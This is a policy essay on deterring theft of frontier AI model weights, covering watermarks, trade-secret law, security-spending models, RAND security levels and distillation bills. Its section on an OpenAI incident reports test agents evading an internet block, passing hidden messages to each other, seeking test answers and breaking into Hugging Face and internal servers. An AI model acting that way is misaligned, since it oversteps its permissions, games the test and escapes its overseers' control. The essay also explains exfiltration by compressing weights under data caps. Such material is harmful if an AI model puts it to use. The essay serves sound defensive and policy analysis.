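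An offshore competitor could exploit this by secretly arranging for somebody to post stolen weights, waiting a week and then downloading them openly. It would still be liable for the theft, but the developer would have to prove the competitor's role. Because everyone else would get the model too, this approach would appeal more to a company that wants to catch up than to one that wants an exclusive product.

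### Proving that a model is stolen

A developer would be able to expose a rival that runs an exact copy of the stolen weights by comparing files. To identify an altered copy, the developer can use a forensic watermark, which is a hidden pattern of tiny changes to the weights.

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, tested a watermark for model weights. They wrote a 128-bit message recording the time and the server or data centre where a copy was made, and added extra bits for error correction. They spread the bits over randomly chosen weights in one layer of a language model, keeping each change small compared with the normal variation among the weights. They chose changes that would interfere as little as possible with the adjustments made by later training. Adding the watermark took a tenth of a second on one chip.

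After further training on 1.2 million tokens (words or parts of words), fewer than 3% of the bits were wrong, and the decoder recovered the whole message. An unrelated model would match a particular 128-bit message by chance about once in 3 × 10<sup>38</sup> tries.

If the copy on each server carries a different watermark message, investigators can also tell which server the weights were stolen from, and access logs may then show who accessed it. In the earlier example, raising the chance of identifying the thief from 50% to 90% would raise the overall chance of conviction from 5% to 9%. To deter thieves as well as catch them, a developer should announce that it uses a watermark but keep the pattern secret.

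The test was fairly gentle. Brown and colleagues didn't deliberately try to remove the watermark, as a competent thief would, and they used far less training than a thief might. In the same paper, they restored a heavily compressed model by training it on a billion tokens, more than 800 times as many as in the watermark test. A thief who compressed the weights to get them out faster might damage the watermark unintentionally. The Miqu case shows that developers already use watermarks, since Mensch described the leaked copy as watermarked, but it doesn't show whether the watermark helped Mistral trace the leak.

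A court should also ask when the developer chose the message and its positions, because someone who picks the positions after seeing the weights can find almost any message in almost any model. The developer can avoid this objection by depositing the message and positions with an independent party before a theft.

Reading this kind of watermark requires the rival's weights, and a rival abroad won't hand them over. The developer can instead look for a fingerprint in the model's answers. One method is to train the model to give a strange, specific reply to a secret question. In 2024 Jiashu Xu and colleagues planted such replies in 11 language models and found that they could survive some further training. A rival could still filter out the reply if it discovered the question.

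A planted reply is stronger evidence of theft than general similarity between two models' answers, because a company that had only distilled the model probably wouldn't have asked the secret question. It could help persuade an American judge to order an inspection of the rival's files. It could also help the government justify sanctions or an export blacklisting, which don't require the rival's cooperation.

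## Whether legal protection replaces spending on security

An AI developer that trusts the courts to deter thieves has less reason to spend money on keeping them out. Economists usually count this as an advantage of trade-secret law, because guards and locks use up money that could go to research. With model weights it could be dangerous, because heavier penalties might lead developers to relax defences that also keep out spies, who don't fear the penalties.

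### The roof that DuPont didn't build

In March 1969, somebody hired Rolfe and Gary Christopher, two photographers in Beaumont, Texas, to take aerial pictures of a chemical plant that DuPont was building. The plant was to make methanol by a secret process, which an expert could have worked out by seeing the unfinished site from above. The Christophers took 16 pictures and refused to name their client. When DuPont sued, they argued that they had stayed in public airspace, broken no law and betrayed no confidence.

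A federal appeals court let the lawsuit go ahead in 1970. In *E. I. duPont deNemours & Co. v. Christopher*, the judges held that the flight was an improper way to discover a secret even if it was otherwise legal. They required owners to take reasonable precautions but wrote that "an impenetrable fortress is an unreasonable requirement". DuPont could have put a roof over the site only at enormous expense.

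Friedman, Landes and Posner (1991), in *Some Economics of Trade Secret Law*, put this reasoning into a model. A company can lose a secret to thieves, with probability p. It can also lose it legally, with probability q, through an accidental leak or because a rival takes the product apart to see how it works. The company spends x on preventing theft and y on preventing the legal losses, and tries to minimise:

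total cost = (p + q − pq) × L + x + y

If the law deters some thieves, theft is less likely to begin with, so each extra security measure prevents fewer thefts and the company buys fewer of them. Friedman and colleagues accept that legal and private protection could in theory reinforce each other, but they think this unlikely. In their view, the DuPont ruling was sensible because it saved DuPont the cost of a roof to hide its unfinished plant and discouraged its rival from paying a pilot to fly over and photograph it.

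The model also shows how distillation could weaken security. A company gains less from stopping a theft if others will probably learn the secret legally anyway. A developer that expects rivals to distil most of its model's abilities within months therefore gains less from guarding the weights.

Lemley (2008), in *The Surprising Virtues of Treating Trade Secrets as IP Rights*, adds that a company has to guard every secret but needs to sue only when someone takes one. Companies that can't rely on the courts also share less with suppliers and new employees who might improve the invention. Lemley cites Robert Sherwood's research in Mexico and Brazil, where trade-secret law was weak and companies built walls, hired armed guards and gave jobs to relatives they could trust. Walls and guards also keep out burglars, so weak trade-secret law probably explains only part of that spending. Sherwood also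 found that companies avoided outside manufacturers who could have used their processes more efficiently, which is better evidence of the law's effect.

In a footnote, Lemley concedes that one fence around many secrets can be cheaper than many lawsuits, though this is less likely if the owner must share the secrets with outsiders. Model weights come close to this exception because one well-guarded system can protect files worth a billion dollars, and customers can use the model without receiving the weights.

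### What courts accept as reasonable

Owners can't rely on the courts alone because, as the legal scholar Douglas Lichtman points out, the "reasonable measures" test limits legal protection to owners who also protect themselves.

Posner (1991), writing as a judge, explained this requirement in *Rockwell Graphic Systems, Incorporated v. DEV Industries, Incorporated*. Rockwell, which made newspaper printing presses, kept its drawings of replacement parts in a vault. Engineers had to show identification, sign the drawings out and agree to keep them confidential. But 200 engineers could make copies, and Rockwell let outside machine shops keep theirs, even shops that had bid for a job and lost. Tens of thousands of copies were circulating outside the vault.

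The trial judge thought Rockwell had been too careless to have any trade secrets. The appeals court disagreed because a reasonable jury could find that Rockwell had done enough to protect them. Posner wrote that "perfect security is not optimum security", since tighter rules would have made it harder for the engineers and machine shops to do their jobs.

Precautions matter to a court mainly as evidence that the secret is valuable and that a rival who has it probably got it improperly. They don't have to be able to stop a determined thief. The jury that convicted Linwei Ding of theft had to accept that Google's measures were reasonable, despite his lawyers' claims about how many people could open the documents.

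A developer could probably meet this standard by limiting access to its weights, logging copies and making staff sign confidentiality agreements. These measures would help a good deal against a rival that recruits the developer's engineers, but much less against an intelligence service that can buy unpublished software exploits or threaten an engineer's family. The DuPont judges even said that owners needn't guard against "the unanticipated, the undetectable, or the unpreventable methods of espionage".

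Courts might now expect stronger security from a frontier laboratory, since it can foresee state hacking. But under the *Rockwell* test, they would still weigh the cost of extra security against its benefit to the owner, without counting harm to the public.

### How much security is worth buying

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, developed a standard model of how much a company should spend on security. The company chooses its new spending, z, to maximise:

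expected net benefit = [v − S(z, v)] × t × λ − z

Here λ is the loss from a breach, t is the chance that someone attempts a breach, and v is the chance that the attempt succeeds without new security spending. S(z, v) is the chance that the attempt succeeds after the company spends z on security.

The company in the model cares only about average outcomes, faces one possible attack and can't influence whether the attack happens. Each extra dollar spent on security makes a breach less likely, but by less than the dollar before, and no finite sum makes the company perfectly safe. For two broad families of functions relating spending to the chance of a breach, Gordon and Loeb showed that the best amount to spend is never more than about 37% (1/e) of the expected loss, and is usually well below that.

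Suppose a theft would cost the developer $1 billion, the chance of an attempt is 50%, and 40% of attempts would succeed. The expected loss is $200 million, so the developer should spend at most $74 million. The best amount depends on how much the spending reduces the chance of success. If S = v ÷ (1 + z/$50 million), which belongs to one of the two families, the first $50 million halves that chance, and the developer should stop there.

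Now suppose a theft would also do $9 billion of harm to other people, for instance through cyberattacks:

| Losses counted | Expected loss without new spending | 37% ceiling | Best spending | Remaining chance of theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's $1 billion | $200 million | $74 million | $50 million | 10% |
| The developer's $1 billion plus $9 billion of public harm | $2 billion | $736 million | $266 million | 3.2% |

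A developer that considers only its own losses therefore spends $216 million too little. Spending that extra money would prevent about $615 million of expected harm to the public.

The 37% rule does not always hold. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* constructs cases that fit the original assumptions but in which the best spending approaches 50% of the expected loss, or close to 100% if one technical condition is relaxed. The rule holds if each extra dollar removes no larger a share of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. It can fail if a fixed sum would block a threat almost completely, as disconnecting a server from every network might.

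The model also treats the threat as constant. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) relaxes this assumption. Real attackers choose their targets and how much effort to put in. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) models such an attacker and finds that defenders who follow Gordon and Loeb's formula generally spend too little on security. In some cases they should spend as much as the entire potential loss.

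Gordon and Loeb excluded national assets and catastrophic losses, because few people facing a catastrophe care only about the average outcome. The $266 million figure is therefore a rough guide, and probably too low.

### Deterring rivals but not spies

The facts of the DuPont case favored relying on the law. The photographs harmed only DuPont and might even have made methanol cheaper for everyone else. Friedman and colleagues note that such benefits to others can make an owner's loss larger than society's. The Christophers were also in Texas, where a judge could order them to name their client and stop circulating the pictures.

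Stolen weights could do far more harm to the public than to their owner. No court can recall the copies, and the thief may be an intelligence service that ignores American law. A penalty that deters some thieves can help those it does not deter if it leads the owner to spend less on security.

Suppose half the attempts in the earlier example come from a foreign company and half from a state service. A new penalty deters the company completely but has no effect on the state. The chance of an attempt falls from 50% to 25%, so the developer's best level of security spending falls from $50 million to $21 million. With less security, an attempt succeeds 28% of the time instead of 20%. The overall chance of theft falls from 10% to 7%, but the chance of theft by the state rises from 5% to 7%.

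If the $9 billion of public harm comes only from state theft, the penalty raises the expected harm by about $186 million while saving the developer $59 million. This assumes that the developer cuts its security budget. Nobody has shown that AI companies respond to penalties this way, and some may care about state theft for reasons other than profit. But a government that raises penalties shouldn't assume that security will stay the same.

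### What relying on the law could do for research

Security can slow research as well as cost money. Posner imagined a team of Rockwell engineers sharing a single drawing because the company banned copying. Researchers who need permission for every experiment on a model's weights would have a similar problem. If stronger remedies let a laboratory trust more of its staff and partners, its research might go faster.

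The best-known evidence comes from the economist Ivan Png's study of the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law from 1979. Nearly all American states have adopted it, according to Villasenor. States adopted it in different years and started with different levels of protection, so Png could compare companies under stronger and weaker laws. In *Law and Innovation* (2017), Png found that stronger protection was associated with more research spending among larger companies and in high-technology industries.

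That result is encouraging for the legal approach, since frontier developers are mostly large and certainly high-tech, but Png measured research spending, not security spending. Companies may have done more research because they expected to keep more of the profits, without reducing their security. The state laws also work mainly through civil suits against former employees and competitors, so the result is weak evidence about foreign spies. Png's *Secrecy and Patents* examines how the same model law affects companies' choice between secrecy and patents. That choice hardly arises for weights, because a company probably can't patent a list of learned numbers.

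The argument for relying on the law is probably stronger for training techniques than for weights. Few people need a copy of the weights, but many researchers need to know the techniques and can carry them to a new employer in their heads.

### Making developers spend more

In *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* (2015), Gordon, Loeb and colleagues argue that companies spend too little on security even when only their own losses are counted. Managers struggle to justify the cost of good security because nobody sees the breaches it prevents. Target, JPMorgan Chase and Sony all increased their spending after a major breach. If an AI laboratory waited for its own breach before doing the same, its weights would already have been stolen.

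Courts or Congress could make trade-secret remedies conditional on much better security. But a developer won't spend more to keep a remedy than the remedy is worth. With a 10% chance of theft and a 5% chance of then collecting $1 billion, the right to sue is worth $5 million, far less than the missing $216 million. A stricter condition would also let some thieves escape liability because their victims had been careless.

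A security mandate could require the spending directly, whether or not anyone ever caught a thief. Deciding what to check is difficult, because regulators can verify more easily that a company has installed a product than that its systems are hard to break into. If the company won't raise its security budget, Gordon, Loeb and colleagues' model implies that it will fund the measure regulators check by cutting measures they don't, which can leave the company less secure. Regulators could reduce this problem by paying skilled hackers to test the defences, or by subsidising security so that the budget grows.

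Villasenor warns that reporting rules can create a new target for hackers. A 2023 executive order, since revoked, would have required AI companies to tell the government how they protected the weights of certain large models. Anyone who stole those reports would have learned how the companies' defences worked. This risk is a good reason not to collect the details in one database, but inspectors could examine them at the laboratory and leave them there.

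Liability for carelessly losing weights would make the developer pay for harm to outsiders. It would work best if victims could trace the harm to the theft, which they rarely could if a spy agency used the model in secret. A developer with $2 billion in assets would also be unable to pay most of a $9 billion claim. As with export fines, fear of liability might also discourage a developer from reporting a theft.

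Compulsory insurance could cover some of the harm that a developer couldn't pay for, and insurers could charge less to developers with better security. But insurers have almost no record of weight thefts to base prices on, and cyber policies often exclude at least some state-backed attacks. A policy that covered only the developer's own losses could make matters worse, because the developer would have less to lose from a theft and the public would still bear the rest of the harm.

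## Comparing legal deterrence with technical security

Good security can stop even thieves who don't fear punishment, but a strong enough attacker may still get in. The level of security a developer needs therefore depends on which attackers it wants to keep out.

### RAND's five security levels

The usual standard for measuring the security of model weights comes from RAND's 2024 study, which lists 38 ways to steal them, including guessing passwords, bribing staff, tampering with suppliers' equipment and breaking in with weapons. The study sorts attackers into five classes by the people, time and money they can put into one operation, and defines a security level (SL) to match each class.

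| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Their resources for one operation | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Access logs, two-step login |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, security tests by outsiders |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million; insiders have less money but more access | Few people with access, an insider-threat programme |
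| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state services | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers of security |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Complete isolation from outside networks, eight independent layers |

The dollar figures are the attackers' budgets. For developers, RAND instead describes effort and lost productivity, which rise steeply from one level to the next. In 2024 RAND estimated that laboratories could carry out most of its urgent recommendations, such as keeping fewer copies of the weights, within about a year. Defences against the most capable states might take five years, and RAND thought no one could yet protect an internet-connected model from those states.

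RAND has since become more optimistic. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that developers could now build SL5 facilities for running finished models, using proven technology. But these data centres would have limited connections, fixed software and very few visitors, so RAND recommends them mainly for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A laboratory that changes its models every week couldn't easily work that way. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to make SL5 practical for American developers. IFP, the think tank that published the proposal, expects the programme to need two to three years of coordination across government.

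RAND's security levels are informed judgements rather than measurements of performance. The experts it interviewed largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top two levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state's top-priority operation.

### How the main defences work

Developers have to guard every copy of the weights, so they can start by keeping fewer copies. Most engineers need to use a model but don't need to read its weights. A developer can give them an interface that returns answers or test results but never the weights file. If two people must approve any direct access, a dishonest engineer needs an accomplice to get it.

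Limits on outgoing data take advantage of the size of the weights. A frontier model's weights can take up terabytes, whereas a written answer takes up a few kilobytes. If hardware caps how much data can leave the servers, an intruder has to send the weights slowly and risk detection for longer. RAND's experts argued heatedly about these caps. Some thought they would work well without getting in the way of customers, and others thought they would work poorly and get in customers' way.

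Access logs record who used which copy of the weights and when. They don't block a theft, but they can help the owner notice it and identify the thief, if the thief can't edit the logs and somebody reads them.

Secure hardware protects the weights while the model is running. In confidential computing, the chip decrypts data only inside a protected area, so an intruder who controls the rest of the server should see only encrypted numbers. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed in 2024 that confidential computing was the right next step, though it wasn't ready for large-scale use. *AI Security Priorities* still ranked it among the four most important tasks in 2026.

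### Compressing the weights

A cap on outgoing data is less useful if the thief can shrink the file. Brown and colleagues modelled an intruder who has already reached the unencrypted weights and sends them out disguised as ordinary answers. The theft fails if the developer notices before the last piece has left:

days needed = compressed size ÷ amount sent each day

chance of success = (1 − daily chance of detection)<sup>days needed</sup>

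Engineers normally compress a model only as far as it can still run efficiently. A thief can compress it much further and repair the damage with extra training. Brown and colleagues shrank a model with 1.5 billion weights about 16-fold, and after retraining it lost only 1.6% of its accuracy on a general-knowledge test. Measurements on a model with 70 billion weights suggested that 160-fold compression might be possible. The researchers estimated that compression could reduce the time needed to steal a frontier model from months to days.

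Suppose a thief can send out 20 gigabytes a day, and the developer has a 2% chance each day of noticing. Stealing a two-terabyte model would take 100 days, and the thief would have a 13% chance of finishing. With 16-fold compression, the theft would take just over six days and succeed 88% of the time. To get the thief's chance back down to 13%, the developer would have to cut the limit on outgoing data to a sixteenth or raise the daily chance of detection to about 28%.

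The experiments used small models, and the repair doesn't always work so well. Brown and colleagues compressed a model with 7 billion weights about tenfold and retrained it much less, and it scored 48.5% on the same test, down from about 70%. Secure hardware might also keep the intruder from reaching unencrypted weights. The finding is still a good reason not to rely on file size alone. An insider who can plug in a drive also doesn't need to send anything over the network.

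### What laboratories have promised

In May 2025 Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls for its newest model, including early limits on outgoing data and a rule that two people must approve access to weights. It aimed them mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommended security roughly in line with SL2 to SL4, depending on what a model could do.

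After a serious failure, OpenAI committed in August to tighter control over access to weights, stronger isolation of research systems and continuous testing with its own models (*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026). It had paused some training to do this work, and its largest planned run of one kind of training was still on hold. The company reported significant costs and delays to its research, which is some of the best public evidence of how expensive better security can be.

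None of these commitments amounts to SL5. They are also self-reported, and outsiders have few ways to check them. *AI Security Priorities* ranks better methods for auditing AI companies' security seventh in importance.

### Cheaper break-ins

AI is reducing the time and money needed for hacking, which weakens any defence that relies on attackers having limited amounts of either. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures this by letting models attack simulated company networks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) reports that by December both OpenAI models had broken into a much harder network in every completed run, without human help. AISI had not deliberately planted a way in. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never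 broke into that network.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, a twentieth of the budget that RAND allowed an amateur. But AISI had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. A frontier laboratory with people watching its systems should be a considerably harder target.

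Thieves can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, though they may not be able to switch off those on OpenAI's models. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that open-weight models had come within four months of frontier models in AISI's tests. AISI cautioned that open models might not repeat the big jumps that closed models made in April. If they do, defenders have only months to prepare for each new level of cyber capability.

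Hacking that needs fewer people is also harder to deter by law. In RAND's scheme, a routine state operation involves about 100 people, any of whom might travel somewhere they could be arrested, boast about the operation or become an informant. If AI agents did most of the work, investigators would have fewer people to arrest, and longer sentences would deter fewer people.

Defenders can use AI too. Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform that OpenAI's models broke into in July 2026, first spotted the intrusion with AI that sorts through security alerts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes using AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

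### When no person ordered the break-in

OpenAI had been testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had blocked their internet access, but the models, running as many separate agents, got around the block through an internal service for installing software. They also used it to leave messages for each other. Some agents then searched for answers to the test, found Hugging Face login credentials exposed online, and used previously unknown flaws to run commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. Agents also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

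The agents were looking for test answers, but an agent sent to steal weights could use similar methods. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to the police before it knew who was responsible. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive said the company strongly believed there had been "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. In its technical report, OpenAI described the models' actions as unintended.

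That leaves no obvious criminal offender, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes intentional access and nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended the access. Prosecutors can't charge a model, and longer prison terms would not deter it. Some agents went ahead after their recorded reasoning described the access as arguably unauthorised, while others refused to take part. OpenAI later found that running the models with the instructions and controls it uses for ChatGPT could reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure more than 100-fold.

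Liability could still give an AI company more reason to contain and monitor its agents, if it expects to pay for the damage they do. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams noticed agents using the message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related incident in July didn't know how serious this was. OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. Google, too, had evidence before anyone acted on it, in its records of Linwei Ding's uploads.

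The law is clearer if somebody deliberately sends an agent to steal weights, because the agent is then a tool and the person who sent it has the necessary intent. A harder case would be a competitor that tells an agent to obtain the best model it can and doesn't ask how. Prosecutors would have to show that a manager knew what the agent would do or deliberately avoided finding out. A higher maximum sentence wouldn't make this easier to prove, though a duty to supervise powerful agents might.

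### Law and security against each thief

| Thief | What security can do | What the law can do | Speed and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider | Keep most staff away from the file, make copying harder and identify whoever tries | Threaten prison and the loss of a career | Many security measures take about a year and slow research; a prosecution can take one to four years |
| Offshore competitor | Stop the criminals or insiders it hires | Reduce its profit through damages, sanctions or lost markets | SL3 costs less than SL4 or SL5; sanctions can take effect immediately but have come years after the theft, and damages later still |
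| State service | Stop routine operations at SL4, and perhaps top-priority ones at SL5 | Frighten some contractors and recruits, but hardly any officers at home | SL5 may take years or require severe limits on how the model runs; penalties are cheap to announce but need an arrest |

Security should come first against insiders because it makes a theft more likely to fail and the thief more likely to be punished. It can't remove every opportunity, since somebody has to maintain the servers. An engineer who can't copy the weights may also take training techniques instead. The law is more useful against the theft of techniques because some can be passed on through a short conversation or a view of a screen, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out.

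Sanctions or an injunction can reduce the value of a stolen copy of the weights to an offshore competitor, which security can't do once it has failed. This advantage is small if the competitor sells only in its home market. Security protects against offshore competitors whether or not they have American assets.

The threat from state services is the strongest reason to invest in security, although even very good security can fail against repeated attempts. RAND estimated that each of the top cyber powers could run more than 100 SL4-type operations a year. If a laboratory's defences stop 95% of attempts, ten independent attempts still have a 40% chance of at least one success. Fewer attempts would greatly reduce that risk, but criminal penalties have little influence over the governments that order the attacks. *AI Security Priorities* ranked a national strategy for deterring state theft and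 sabotage as the most important task of all, but not among the ten most cost-effective, a ranking that also accounts for how hard each task would be to carry out.

### How logs make sentences count

The engineer from the earlier examples can show how law and security work together. The engineer has a $2 million offer and a 5% chance of conviction, and prison would mean a $2 million loss. Suppose the buyer pays only on delivery, 40% of attempts succeed, and the chance of conviction is the same whether or not the attempt succeeds. Logs that revealed every attempt would again raise the chance of conviction to 20%. Suppose tighter access controls would also cut the chance of success to 10%.

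| Change | Expected payment | Expected prison cost | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $800,000 | $100,000 | $700,000 |
| Sentence doubled | $800,000 | $200,000 | $600,000 |
| Better logs | $800,000 | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Tighter access | $200,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Better logs and tighter access | $200,000 | $400,000 | −$200,000 |
| All three | $200,000 | $800,000 | −$600,000 |

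With better logs, the engineer is four times as likely to serve a prison sentence, so doubling the sentence adds four times as much expected prison time as it would without them. A government that wants to deter insiders with longer sentences therefore has a reason to make laboratories keep good logs first.

Legal risk can strengthen security in turn by making insiders harder to recruit. RAND's experts gave criminal gangs four out of five for their ability to use bribery against an average technology company, and gave the most capable states five. Suppose a foreign service can quietly approach everyone with access to the weights, and each person has a 2% chance of agreeing to help. The fear of prison might halve that chance:

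| People with access | Chance that at least one agrees at 2% each | Chance at 1% each |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 98% | 87% |
| 20 | 33% | 18% |

In a group of 200, the service would probably find someone despite the threat of prison. In a group of 20, the same threat would nearly halve its chance of finding someone. Some of RAND's experts wanted laboratories to cut the number of people who can access the weights to the low tens, though others thought this was unnecessary or impractical. Any honest employee the service approached could also report it, so it would have to be more careful than this example assumes.

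## Judging a proposal for tougher penalties

A proposal that would stop an engineer in San Francisco may do nothing about a company in Shenzhen. The same short procedure can test either kind:

1. Name the thief, and what they would do with the weights.
2. Find the weakest link between the theft and the punishment. Somebody has to notice the theft, identify the thief, reach the thief or their property, and prove the case.
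3. Ask whether the proposal strengthens that link. If it only makes the punishment bigger, ask whether the thief would ever feel the difference.
4. Count the costs, including the costs to people who never steal anything.

### Doubling the maximum sentence

Suppose Congress doubled the maximum prison sentence for trade-secret theft under § 1832 from 10 years to 20. This could affect only insiders, since companies can't be imprisoned and state hackers are out of reach while they stay in their own country. In the running example, the least likely step toward punishment is detecting the theft, and a longer maximum sentence wouldn't raise the chance of detection above one in four.

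A higher maximum would also leave most sentences unchanged, because judges rarely approach the existing one. The main exception is a single-count case over weights worth $1 billion, where the guidelines recommend at least 188 months. For the example engineer, going from 120 months to 188 would raise the expected prison cost from $250,000 to about $392,000 before discounting, which is still well below the $2 million bribe.

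### More investigators and faster reporting

Extra investigators and quicker reports can instead raise the chance of punishment. The table starts with the same engineer, who faces a 5% chance of conviction and would lose $2 million from four years in prison. The improvements are guesses, and each of the last three rows also includes the improvements above it in that group.

| Change | Chance of conviction | Expected prison cost |
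|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | $100,000 |
| Maximum doubled, but judges impose the same sentences | 5% | $100,000 |
| Maximum doubled, and judges double their sentences | 5% | $200,000 |
| Faster reporting: police catch 80% of identified thieves, not 50% | 8% | $160,000 |
| More investigators as well: they identify 75% of thieves, not 50% | 12% | $240,000 |
| Better logs as well: owners notice half of thefts, not a quarter | 24% | $480,000 |

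Faster reporting alone would deter theft less than actually doubling sentences. It could still change the outcome of a particular case, since Linwei Ding came within a day of leaving for Beijing. But police and prosecutors cannot act on a theft that the owner never notices, so money for investigators achieves more once laboratories keep good logs.

California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, usually within 15 days. Theft of weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or injury, so a developer whose best model was stolen and sold to a foreign buyer might have nothing to report under that provision. Requiring developers to report thefts confidentially to the FBI within a few days would close this gap with little burden. The requirement would need to include some protection for companies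 that report their own mistakes, or they would have a reason not to look hard for thefts.

### Two bills about distillation

The two most relevant bills of 2026 concern foreign companies that distil American models. Both followed public accusations by AI developers. The White House made the same accusation on 23 April 2026, when its science office issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, describing "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" run mainly from China. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the White House promises in the memorandum to share information with AI companies, develop better defences with them and explore ways to hold the culprits accountable. The memorandum doesn't commit the government to any penalty. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a policy memo from the think tank IAPS, criticises the memorandum for leaving out enforcement plans and the connection with chip exports.

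Deterrence now seems to be limited more by a lack of punishment than by failures to detect or identify distillers. Anthropic has named three Chinese laboratories as distillers, and in September US agencies called distillers' tactics "aggressive, malicious, and targeted", according to *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (Kelley, 2026). But as of mid-October, Washington hadn't put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026).

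The U.S. House's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283) and the U.S. Senate's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (BLADE Act, S. 5252) are both meant to supply the punishment. Each would have the Commerce Department investigate for 180 days, publish a list of attackers, and act against the brokers who sell them fraudulent accounts. The bills differ in what happens to a company that Commerce identifies.

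| | H.R. 8283 | BLADE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | A committee of officials votes on whether to add the company | Commerce must add it |
| Attacks that count for listing | Those after the first investigation | Past attacks too |
| Blocking sanctions | The President may impose them | The President must impose them |
| Way out | Officials can simply decline to act | The President can waive either penalty after certifying to Congress that this serves the national interest |

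H.R. 8283 has moved further. The House Foreign Affairs Committee shifted the main responsibility from the State Department to the Commerce Department, then approved the bill 43–0 on 22 April. In June its sponsor, Bill Huizenga, proposed adding the whole bill to a larger one, apparently the annual defence authorisation bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) contains his proposal but does not show whether the House adopted it.

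*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defence bill. A month later, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) still urged Washington to pass H.R. 8283. Two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced the BLADE Act. If Congress adds H.R. 8283 to the defence bill, House and Senate negotiators would still have to agree on its wording, including whether to use "may" or "shall".

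### Do the bills cover stolen weights?

Huizenga has described the House bill as a response to attacks that copy components such as model weights and architectures, according to WIRX's *Huizenga legislation seeks to prevent theft of AI technology from US firms*. The bill's text is poorly suited to addressing such attacks.

Both bills punish a "model extraction attack", defined as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities "to replicate, develop, train, or improve another AI model". The attacker must also have got around access controls, used false or unauthorised credentials, or broken terms of service that specifically forbid training on the model's answers. The House text attaches those conditions to "such querying", a phrase written with chatbots in mind, but someone who copies a file off a server hasn't queried anything. The Senate text uses "such extraction", which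 fits a break-in better.

| What the thief does | H.R. 8283 | BLADE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the model through false accounts and trains a rival on the answers | Covered | Covered |
| Copies the weights and trains a new model with their help | Doubtful | Probably covered |
| Copies the weights and simply runs them | Probably not covered | Doubtful |

The problem in the last row is the word "another." A state service that runs a stolen model to find software flaws has the same model on a different computer, so it hasn't developed another one. The government could reply that an exact copy is the clearest case of replication, and that both bills' opening statements list weights among the "capabilities" to be protected. That argument is reasonable, and courts usually give officials some latitude in applying sanctions. But I would not want a deterrent to depend on it, because deterrence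 depends on what the thief believes, and a lawyer might well tell the thief that the government's argument could fail.

Both bills also leave out models that a laboratory hasn't released, though its most valuable weights may belong to one of these. They protect only models that people reach through a programming interface or another "consumer-facing" interface.

One extra clause covering the unauthorised copying of a closed model's weights, whatever the thief does with them, would fix all this. Meanwhile, the government can already sanction a foreign company over stolen weights under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, even if the thief never builds a second model.

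### Whether sanctions should be automatic

Just Security prefers the House's wording, under which the President "may" impose sanctions. A President who can delay sanctions, or drop them if a laboratory closes its fake accounts, has bargaining power that a mandatory trigger would remove.

The US government has already held back sanctions to protect trade talks, so a Chinese laboratory could reasonably expect it to do so again. The BLADE Act would make withholding sanctions harder, but not impossible. An administration that didn't want to sanction a company could use the waiver or fail to identify the company as an attacker, since under the bill Commerce would determine which companies, "if any", carried out attacks.

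A company that has never distilled an American model and one that has been doing it for years also face different choices. Suppose listing and blocking together would cost either of them $700 million, and the chances of being punished are as follows:

| | H.R. 8283 | BLADE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Chance if the company distils from now on | 30% | 80% |
| Chance if it never starts | 0% | 0% |
| Chance if it has distilled before but stops now | 10% | 70% |
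| Expected cost of starting | $210 million | $560 million |
| Expected cost of carrying on rather than stopping | $140 million | $70 million |

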